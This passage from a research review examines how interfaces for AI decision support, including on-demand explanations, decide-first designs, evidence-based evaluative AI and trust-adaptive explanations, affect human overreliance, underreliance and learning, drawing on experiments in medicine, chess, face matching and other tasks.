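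Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose it in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians working unaided. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, which looks like anchoring. Yet the physicians who saw a recommendation chose one of the top-rated treatments 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the AI would have given 31.8%. Unaided physicians did so 47.1% of the time, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

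Many physicians adapted the advice, for instance by keeping the recommended fluids but changing the drugs. When the advice was poor, 38.8% chose a treatment one step away from the AI's, compared with 25.5% of unaided physicians, though this difference could also be due to chance. Treatments one step away were far more likely to be top-rated than those further away. Several physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient or reassess the case.

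Physicians did not choose better treatments when the advice was less directive. Those who saw two or three options to consider chose a top-rated treatment 47.9% of the time. Those who saw options to avoid chose one 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw a single recommendation.

The theory of insufficient adjustment predicts that physicians will stop one step from the AI's answer, and in this study doing so often led to a good treatment. But the study used only six cases, and in those with poor advice the best treatments were mostly close to the AI's. A physician who makes the same small adjustment when the right treatment is several steps away will still be wrong.

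## Asking for explanations in order to learn

A doctor may open an explanation because she wants to get better at her job, or simply out of curiosity, even if she has no doubts about the rating. She could learn about her patients or about the program:

- Learning the task means getting better at judging patients. To test for it, researchers would compare how well she later does without the program with how well similar doctors do who never saw the explanations.
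- Learning how the AI behaves means getting better at predicting its answers, and especially its errors. To test for it, researchers would show her new patients and ask which ratings she expects to be wrong.

A clinician can learn when a program's risk ratings are likely to be wrong without getting better at judging patients herself, and vice versa. If she finds out that the program treats people who quit smoking 20 years ago as current smokers, she knows to doubt its ratings for those patients, but she is no better at judging patients without it. If an explanation teaches her that kidney disease raises the risk of a heart attack, she may judge patients better without knowing any more about when the program fails.

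Her accuracy while using the program is not evidence of either, because she may simply be copying its answers.

### Trying first

People who try a problem before getting help have their own answer, and usually a reason for it. An explanation that contradicts that reason shows them what to change. People who read the explanation instead of trying can accept the answer, and they get no practice at working it out.

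In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested what people learn from a simulated AI's explanations. Participants saw pictures of two meals and chose the one with more of a certain nutrient. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat, and each fact came up in three questions. Participants answered the first without help, the second with one of several kinds of help, and the third without help.

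The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved between the first question and the third:

- Learning = (accuracy after − accuracy before) ÷ (1 − accuracy before)

Someone who went from 50% to 75% would score 0.5. For people who got worse, the researchers divided the drop by their initial accuracy. Each of the three experiments compared one AI design with two kinds of feedback given after people answered. One told them only whether they were right, and the other added an explanation.

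| AI design | Learning with the AI | Learning with right or wrong only | Learning with right or wrong and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation shown together (251 people) | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Decide-first, then both (268 people) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation (221 people) | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three AI designs improved people's answers while the help was on the screen, but only the explanation without a recommendation produced more learning than being told "right" or "wrong". Repeating the experiment with new participants gave the same result. To use the explanation, people had to look for the avocado and work out which meal it pointed to, and that small step was enough to help them learn.

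The decide-first result casts doubt on the idea that making an attempt is what matters. Participants made an attempt, read the same explanation as the feedback group, and learned no more than people who got no explanation. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that they may have accepted or rejected the AI's answer without thinking about the reasons. People who got feedback also found out for certain whether they were wrong, while those who got the AI's advice were warned that it was sometimes mistaken. An attempt may help only if people then find out that it failed.

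On-demand explanations most resemble the first row of the table, because the recommendation is already visible when the user asks for an explanation. People who ask for the reasons might read them more carefully than people who get them automatically, but this study could not test that because it had no request button. It also tested learning only within a single session, which typically lasted six minutes, and its AI was always right.

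### Hints on request

Tutoring software has offered help on request for decades, usually as a series of hints that become more specific until the last one gives the answer. In 2000, Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger reported that students using a geometry tutor often misused these hints. Some waited a long time to ask, even when they needed help. When students did ask, they tended to skip through the early hints, which explained the principle, to reach the answer.

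Ryan Baker, Koedinger and others found in 2004 that "gaming the system", which includes clicking through hints to get the answer, was more closely linked to poor learning than any other off-task behaviour they studied. Struggling students may be more likely to game the system, so the link doesn't prove that gaming caused the poor learning. But later work by Benjamin Shih, Koedinger and Richard Scheines suggested that students who paused to think after seeing the answer learned more, perhaps because they were working out why it was right.

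Too much help replaces a learner's own work, and too little leaves the learner stuck. Tutoring researchers call this the "assistance dilemma." *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* (Chen, 2026) applies the idea to language models. A request button leaves learners to decide how much help to get, and they may not be able to judge this well.

### Help chosen by the learner or timed by the system

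Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested such a button in a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess-club students. All the students played training games on the software described in *Research platform overview*. Alerts marked positions that offered an important opportunity, without revealing the move. After the students moved, the software confirmed that they had found the best move or showed it with an explanation. The researchers randomly gave some students a button that revealed the best move and the idea behind it before they moved.

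INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that students who could request AI help by pressing a button improved by 30%, while those without the button improved by 64%. Students with the button did better in the training games at first, but the others eventually caught up. Requests for help rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. The button reduced learning as much for more skilled players as for beginners. The most motivated students were less affected, but they still learned less than they would have without it.

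The gap remained when the researchers retested students weeks after the training ended. The students understood the drawback of using the option. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* quotes one who told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Glessmer (2026) notes that when students with the button chose a type of training for the future, 40% chose "no tips", the most popular option.

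Students with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said using it made them feel they had accomplished less. If learning were proportional to the number of games, this drop would have cut the 64% gain to about 49%. By this rough estimate, lost practice would explain a little under half the gap, and the rest would come from learning less in each game.

The harm seemed to come from requests on positions that were difficult but within the student's ability. Requests on very easy or very hard positions made little difference. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because students chose when to ask.

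Poulidis concludes that organisations should resist giving learners unlimited control over AI help. But the button changed the content of the help as well as its timing, because it showed students which move to play, whereas the automatic alerts prompted them to think. To isolate the effect of control, the study would have needed a group that was shown moves at times the software chose, or one that could request only alerts. The button also gave the answer and the reasons together, so the result may not apply to a doctor who can already see the rating and requests only the reasons.

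An experiment with GPT-4 suggests that the content of the help matters a great deal. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found that students used the model as a "crutch" while practising and then did worse alone. A version with safeguards that encouraged students to work on the problem largely removed the harm.

Help that students cannot refuse has its own drawbacks. In the first experiment of *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), 121 physics students had to use a system that recommended help. Low achievers who received AI-generated hints improved by 0.67 standard deviations. High achievers showed no significant improvement, and their ability to manage their own learning fell by 0.48 standard deviations.

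### Time spent working alone

Researchers can also keep the help button and vary the penalty for pressing it. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone, then spent 20 minutes with or without access to AI help, and then worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one random object, without reasons. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points for each request.

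| | No AI | Requests cost 0.18 | Requests cost 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | – | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Gain in objects placed correctly per minute when working alone | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the final stage | 92 | 87 | 112 |

The pattern is consistent with easy help getting in the way of learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference in requests, and the difference in gains between the cheaper-request group and the group without AI, were significant only at the 10% level in one-sided tests. Accuracy in the final stage was about the same in all three groups. The clearest difference was that people given cheaper help were slower without it.

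How often people asked did not predict how much they improved, once the researchers accounted for starting ability. The share of time people spent working before asking did predict improvement, though the 95% interval only just excluded zero (0.125, interval 0.002 to 0.246). This is a correlation, and people who keep trying before they ask may differ in other ways. It fits the chess results, where requests did the most harm on problems students could have solved themselves. Two doctors who open the same number of explanations in a day could learn very different amounts if one opens them after judging each patient and the other opens them before.

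### Learning the AI's mistakes

People can also learn the wrong things from an AI. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the rest the rule was reversed. People working alone made few mistakes. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 samples but was always wrong about those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

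In the second experiment, with 199 participants, people with the AI misclassified 35% of those samples, compared with 6% for people without it. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it still misclassified 18% of such samples, compared with 5% for the others. They were also more likely to extend the AI's error to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where neither answer was correct (58% against 43%).

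People who had relied on the AI seem to have picked up its particular error, rather than just being slow to start paying attention again. Inattention should also have caused mistakes on samples with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones, which were about as hard to judge. The AI had been right about those samples, and its former users misclassified only 2% of them.

In a third experiment, some participants did the task alone before they had the AI. They misclassified 7% of the critical samples at first, but 37% once the AI started giving wrong answers, so knowing how to do the task did not stop them from following the AI.

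People can learn how often an AI is wrong without learning to avoid its errors. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the task with 243 people and an AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. More than 80% of the people who used it said they noticed mistakes. On average, they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. Yet they misclassified about a third of the samples it got wrong. Participants didn't predict the AI's errors on new samples, so the experiment can't show whether they had failed to spot the pattern or had spotted it and followed the AI anyway.

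Some participants had read a warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. When they later worked without the AI, they got 15% of the critical samples wrong, compared with 24% for people who had used it without a warning and 6% for people who had never used it. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups could be due to chance.

The AI in these experiments gave answers automatically and without reasons. With explanations, people could notice a faulty rule more easily, but they could also learn it more directly. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) studied this with 607 laypeople who played an investment game and 153 property experts who estimated asking prices for German flats. Some participants worked alone, some saw an AI's predictions, and some saw predictions with feature weights.

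The weights changed how people used the information they had and what they believed about the task, which also affected their decisions in related areas. But people revised their beliefs selectively, in line with confirmation bias, so misconceptions could persist and even build up. Suppose an estate agent overrates balconies and underrates insulation. If the AI gives a large weight to both, she may take the balcony weight as proof that she was right and pay little attention to the insulation weight, which would leave her more confident but no better at pricing flats.

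Even someone who reads every weight fairly can draw the wrong lesson, because the weights describe the model rather than the market. An AI might give balconies a large weight because newer buildings tend to have them. Knowing this helps an agent predict what the AI will do, but the weight does not show that adding a balcony would raise a flat's price by that amount.

### Why junior staff want explanations more

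For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care units. The researchers showed participants a prototype that predicts when a patient will get worse and lists the main factors behind each prediction. They conclude that junior clinicians may want detailed explanations because they are still developing their clinical reasoning and can use the AI to learn. Senior clinicians may use the AI mainly to confirm their own view, and look at the explanation when the AI disagrees with them or offers something new.

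This conclusion rests on few people. Only two of the 14 mentioned experience as a reason for needing explanations, and only three had worked for less than 10 years. A senior nurse made the clearest statement, that junior staff are "the ones who need the explanations more so than the senior people".

Still, it is plausible that people with the most to learn want explanations most, and they are also the least able to spot a bad one. One senior doctor in the interviews preferred an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". A first-year doctor has less to compare it with. If the program lists a normal heart rate as a danger sign, an experienced nurse will probably notice, but a beginner may believe it because she lacks the knowledge she opened the explanation to get. The novice medical students in the experiment by Teng and colleagues were in this position, and misleading explanations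 made their diagnoses worse.

Experience may also affect how much people learn from working with AI. In a three-month experiment reported in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), AI improved the work of practising patent lawyers while they were using it. On a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than the control group. They may have known enough to judge which parts of the AI's drafts were worth remembering, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

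If senior staff open explanations mainly when they disagree with the AI, they won't see the ones that give bad reasons for a correct rating. A junior doctor could then learn those reasons without a senior colleague noticing and correcting them.

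## Interface designs that keep the choice and limit the bias

A request button lets users decide when to look at AI output, but it doesn't stop them from anchoring on what they see or overlooking mistakes they share with the AI. Researchers have tried adding steps before the request, changing what users see, and deciding for users when to show extra help.

### The button on its own

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of request in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Participants saw pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same man. A real face-recognition model judged about 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

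In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They pressed the key for 26.5% of those pairs. Accuracy was about the same in both conditions. When seeing the answer required a keypress, people did slightly worse if the AI was right (p = 0.049) and slightly better if it was wrong, though the improvement could be due to chance.

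In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer. The model's similarity score for the two faces appeared automatically for half of the pairs and on request for the rest. People requested it for 12.0% of pairs when the AI was right and 19.9% when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on 7.5% of the pairs, so about 12% of the requests were for pairs it got wrong. People targeted the AI's errors better than the film reviewers in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, but still didn't request the score for four in five of them. Overall accuracy was again about the same.

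People tended to follow the AI when they asked for its answer and to reject its answer when they asked for the score. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people request an answer when they are undecided and a score when they already doubt the answer. Because the score gives no reasons, fuller explanations may work differently. Kokje and colleagues note that people in Papenkordt's study followed the AI more when they asked for explanations.

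### Deciding first, then asking

An interface could require users to record their own judgement before they can ask for the AI's answer. This guarantees that they first assess the case independently, which an on-demand button allows but does not require. However, it adds time to every case and prevents users from asking immediately.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested the first half of this idea in *Not All Trust is the Same*. They asked 298 people to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from an AI that was wrong about four of the students. Some participants saw the AI's answer immediately, and others saw it after recording their own. About half of each group also saw the three facts about the student that best fitted the AI's answer.

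Deciding first raised the odds of agreeing with the AI's wrong answers by about 58% (p = 0.001). That increase would raise overreliance from 40% to 51%, for example. People who decided first also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8.

Explanations affected trust differently in the two designs. Among people who decided first, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among those who saw the AI's answer immediately, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. But explanations had no significant effect on overreliance, and trust ratings correlated only weakly (0.25) with how often people agreed with the AI. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who found the student data easy to assess may have trusted the AI more because it confirmed their own reasoning.

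The increase in overreliance is surprising, but deciding first can't prevent mistakes that people make on their own. When there are two possible answers and people keep the mistakes they share with the AI:

- Overreliance = m + (1 − m) × s

Here m is the share of the AI's errors that people also make without the AI, and s is how often they give up a correct answer when the AI contradicts it. Overreliance cannot fall below m, even if people never give up a correct answer (s = 0).

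In a third experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 86 people judged some face pairs first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. When the AI was wrong, their first answer was also wrong 25.6% of the time, and they switched from a correct answer to the AI's in 16.2% of the remaining cases. Overreliance (ending up with the AI's wrong answer) was therefore about 38%, compared with 28% when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

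The researchers attribute the extra overreliance to mistakes that people shared with the AI, which never triggered a message. But the same pairs appeared in every design, so people would probably have made about as many of these mistakes under automatic display. The increase seems instead to have come from people giving up correct answers. A message that appears only after a disagreement may feel like a correction, even though the researchers had told participants that the AI could be wrong. The messages also led people to correct more of their own mistakes, and underreliance fell from 6% to 4%. Overall accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 92.3% under automatic display, a difference that could be due to chance.

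Results probably differ between tasks because deciding before seeing the AI's answer matters most when people would otherwise not look at the case. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where forcing designs reduced overreliance, people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately may have accepted it without studying the plate. Two faces side by side are hard to ignore, so seeing the AI's answer early harms people's judgment less. A student's record can also contain evidence for either answer, which gives people little reason to defend a first guess.

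Expertise may matter too. Spillner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often when they decided before seeing its advice. Professionals may have better grounds for their first judgement or be more reluctant to change it.

In these decide-first experiments, users saw the AI's answer without requesting it, so the results do not show what happens when users decide first and can then choose whether to ask for it.

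### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed removing the recommendation. In this hypothesis-driven support, the user chooses an option to consider and the program shows evidence for and against it. Miller compares this to a friend who asks what you are thinking of doing and points out the strengths and weaknesses of that idea, instead of telling you what to do and defending the advice.

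Miller's example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as plausible. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour and scarring support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry and itchiness count against it. The doctor chooses which diagnoses to explore and sees contrary evidence without having to ask for it.

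This could limit confirmation bias without requiring people to avoid early opinions. Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. Those who settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

Miller expects the design to take more mental effort and acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence as well. The design is meant for important, infrequent decisions, when users have time to explore. The shortlist could also mislead users, because a doctor may never consider the correct diagnosis if the program leaves it out.

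#### Calculating the weight of evidence

To build such a system, Le and colleagues used a measure called the weight of evidence, which *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) had applied to AI explanations. It compares how likely a finding is if an option is true with how likely it is otherwise:

- Weight of evidence = log [P(finding if the option is true) ÷ P(finding if it is false)]

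A positive weight supports the option and a negative weight counts against it. Adding the weights to the logarithm of the starting odds gives the logarithm of the final odds. Suppose half of a doctor's patients are at high risk, so the starting odds are even and their logarithm is zero. One patient has these three findings:

| Finding | Share of high-risk patients with it | Share of other patients with it | Weight for "high risk" |
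|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 80% | 60% | +0.29 |
| Smoker | 60% | 30% | +0.69 |
| Clear scan of the arteries | 10% | 60% | −1.79 |
| Total | | | −0.81 |

A total of −0.81 means odds of about 0.44 to 1, or a 31% chance of high risk. An ordinary program would display "low risk". If the doctor can see the weights, she can tell that this result depends entirely on the scan. If she knows the scan was blurred, she can ignore its weight and add the other two, which total 0.98 and give a 73% chance of high risk.

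Adding the weights this way assumes that the findings are independent within each group of patients. If smokers tend to have high blood pressure, the total counts some evidence twice. Even when the interface hides the recommendation, users can often tell from the weights which option the AI favours.

With only two options, evidence for one is equally strong evidence against the other, so users learn nothing new by exploring both. The design is more useful when there are at least three.

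#### An experiment with house prices

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence but wasn't told which price it referred to. The third saw evidence about all three prices and no recommendation. Participants divided 100 points between the prices, and the researchers calculated a Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Lower scores are better.

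| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence without the AI's answer | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw evidence for every price made better decisions than either of the other groups, and took no longer. However, the AI was wrong on half the houses. Compared with the recommendation, evidence for every price reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points and increased disagreement with right ones by 6.6. If these rates held with an AI that was right more than about 76% of the time, people would lose more correct answers than they gained. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the evidence improved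 on people's unaided judgement.

A smaller group of 95 people did the same task and explained their choices. Those who saw evidence for every price used the evidence more, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. But evidence can mislead people as much as a recommendation can. For one expensive house, the evidence favoured "medium" and counted strongly against "high", and all the participants chose "medium".

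#### An experiment with evidence on request

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) came closer to Miller's proposal by letting people decide when to see the evidence. In Germany, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. They had 20 facts about each stranger and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. One group had a button for evidence in favour and another for evidence against.

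| What participants had | Brier score | Average time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| The AI's probability | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence, shown automatically | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| The AI's probability and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The group with buttons had the worst average score, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.154). People with buttons took significantly longer than those who worked alone or saw only the AI's probability, but did not report significantly more mental effort.

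Of the 91 people with buttons, 57 opened both kinds of evidence for every stranger, although Kornowicz describes engagement with the evidence as limited. They usually pressed the two buttons within a few seconds of each other, so there is little sign that they looked only for supporting evidence. But they may not have used much of what they read. When asked how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the strangers, compared with 3.1 among people without AI.

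The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. Le and colleagues offered three answers, so evidence about each could add information, while Kornowicz asked about two possibilities. Le and colleagues also collected more judgements from each participant and showed some of the evidence by default. Neither experiment tested experts making decisions with real consequences, the setting where Miller expects the design to be useful.

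#### Trust and the cost in time

In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues, 2026), 360 people learned to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous with an AI's help. Half could change a mushroom's features and see the effect on the AI's probabilities and feature weights, while the rest saw a fixed display. The researchers call the adjustable version "evaluative AI", but it is only loosely related to Miller's design because people could see the AI's prediction.

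The adjustable display did not significantly change people's trust in the AI or their satisfaction with the explanations. In a later test without the display, participants could classify each mushroom themselves or hand the decision to the AI without seeing its answer. They kept 65% of the decisions and were wrong on 44.8% of those, compared with about 20% for the AI. Handing over every decision would have raised their accuracy from about 64% to about 80%. Being able to explore the AI's reasoning did not make them significantly more willing to use it.

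Hypothesis-driven support shifted people's decision criterion least in Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, but it was also the slowest design. Sporsem and colleagues point out that users may also find a recommendation easier.

Another weakness is that all the evidence usually comes from one model, so an error in that model can affect every option. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes having several models, with different sources and ways of reasoning, debate the options. Users could then examine and contest the arguments. The proposed system has not been tested.

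### Help that depends on the user's trust

A program could also choose what to show based on the user's state. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. For each of 30 cases, participants decided alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and decided again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

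Doctors were worse at judging when to rely on the AI when their trust in it was very high or very low. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% if it was higher.

The researchers therefore gave people reasons for the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when their trust was above 8. In one experiment, 60 people answered science questions with help from Llama 3.1, a language model. Half received these explanations. The table covers cases where participants initially disagreed with the AI.

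| | No explanations | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Overreliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Experiments with a simulated AI, including those with doctors, also found benefits. Showing the same explanations in every case helped less, and always showing supporting explanations lowered accuracy in the diagnosis task. The researchers suspect that people who were shown explanations every time saw too many misleading ones and stopped trusting them.

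The size of the benefit is uncertain. An explanation can change a person's trust, and so change whether their later cases count as low-trust or high-trust, which means the groups in the table may not be fully comparable. Waiting may also have helped, because people shown supporting explanations had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause reduced overreliance among people with high trust, even without an explanation.

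The method would be difficult to use in a hospital. Participants learned the correct answer after every case, which doctors seldom do, and rated their trust each time. Attempts to estimate trust from how people used the AI instead did not reliably detect low or high trust. High trust is also not always a problem, because if an AI is much more accurate than its users, giving them reasons to doubt it could lead them to reject correct answers.

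#### Whether steering is compatible with agency

Users still make the final decision under this design, but the program selects which side of the argument they see. It shows a sceptical doctor reasons to accept its answer and a trusting doctor reasons to doubt it. Neither doctor has asked for this or can tell what the other would have seen.

A program that selects reasons according to the user's trust can support agency if it helps users act on their own aims. A doctor who wants to avoid careless agreement might welcome a reminder of what could be wrong. But she needs to know how the program selects its reasons, or she may mistake a one-sided list for a balanced summary. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system models their trust, and warn that others could use the same technique to manipulate people.

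A useful test of an intervention is whether users would still accept it if they understood it. A doctor could agree in advance to a short pause whenever her trust in the AI is high. But one of the researchers' interventions deceived people with low trust by showing them the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds when the AI was doing no extra reasoning. It also didn't reduce underreliance.

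Designers could keep the benefit and give users more control by making both sides available at any time. The program would open the side it predicts the user needs, explain why, and let the user turn off automatic opening.

### Checking a random share of agreements

None of these designs specifically targets the mistakes that users share with the AI. In the earlier example, the doctor and the program agreed on 80 of 100 patients and were both wrong about 15 of them.

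The program could ask her to check a random fifth of the cases where she and it agree. She would check 16 more patients, and on average both would have been wrong about three of them. How many of those mistakes she corrected would depend on how she checked. A new test, or a colleague who hasn't seen either judgement, would be more likely to reveal a mistake than the program's explanation, which is not independent of its rating.

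If cases are selected for checking at random, the doctor can't infer from a request to check that her answer is wrong, as she could from a message that appears only after a disagreement. Random selection also lets the hospital fairly estimate how often the doctor and the AI are wrong when they agree. If good checks on 200 agreed cases found 38 mistakes, the estimated rate would be 19%, with a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 24%. The hospital could then check more often among the kinds of patient for whom shared mistakes are most common.

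The main drawback is that most checks find nothing. In the third face-matching experiment, only 2.3% of agreed answers were wrong, so it would take about 44 checks to reach one mistake. Yet those shared mistakes made up 28% of the errors that remained at the end. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed error is and how long each check takes. Required checks also override the doctor's choice not to investigate, although she still makes the final decision.

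Kokje and colleagues did not ask people to check answers on which they and the AI agreed, so their experiment shows how many mistakes such checks could cover, but not how many of those mistakes people would correct. The other experiments on decide-first, hypothesis-driven and trust-based designs did not test random checks either.

### The designs compared

None of these experiments measured user agency directly, so the second column describes what users control. Where there are two figures, the first is for the design and the second for its comparison group. A dash means there is no separate result.

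| Design | What users control | Overreliance | Underreliance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand inference (Kokje and colleagues) | Whether and when to see the AI's answer | No significant change | Slightly higher | – |
| On-demand similarity score (Kokje and colleagues) | Whether and when to see the score | No significant change | No significant change | – |
| Decide-first (Spillner and colleagues) | Their first and final judgements, but not when the AI's answer appears | Higher | – | 16.4 minutes; 13.8 minutes |
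| Decide-first, with the AI's answer only after disagreement (Kokje and colleagues) | Their first and final judgements, but not when the AI's answer appears | 38%; 28% | 4%; 6% | – |
| Evidence for every option (Le and colleagues) | Which options to weigh | 53%; 74% | 24%; 18% | No significant change |
| Evidence on request (Kornowicz) | Whether and when to see evidence | – | – | 52 seconds; 41 seconds with the AI's probability alone |
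| Explanations matched to trust (Srinivasan and Thomason) | The final judgement, but not which reasons appear | 42%; 56% when trust was high | 44%; 65% when trust was low | 15-second wait with supporting explanations |
| Random checks of agreed cases | The final judgement, but not which cases to check | – | – | – |
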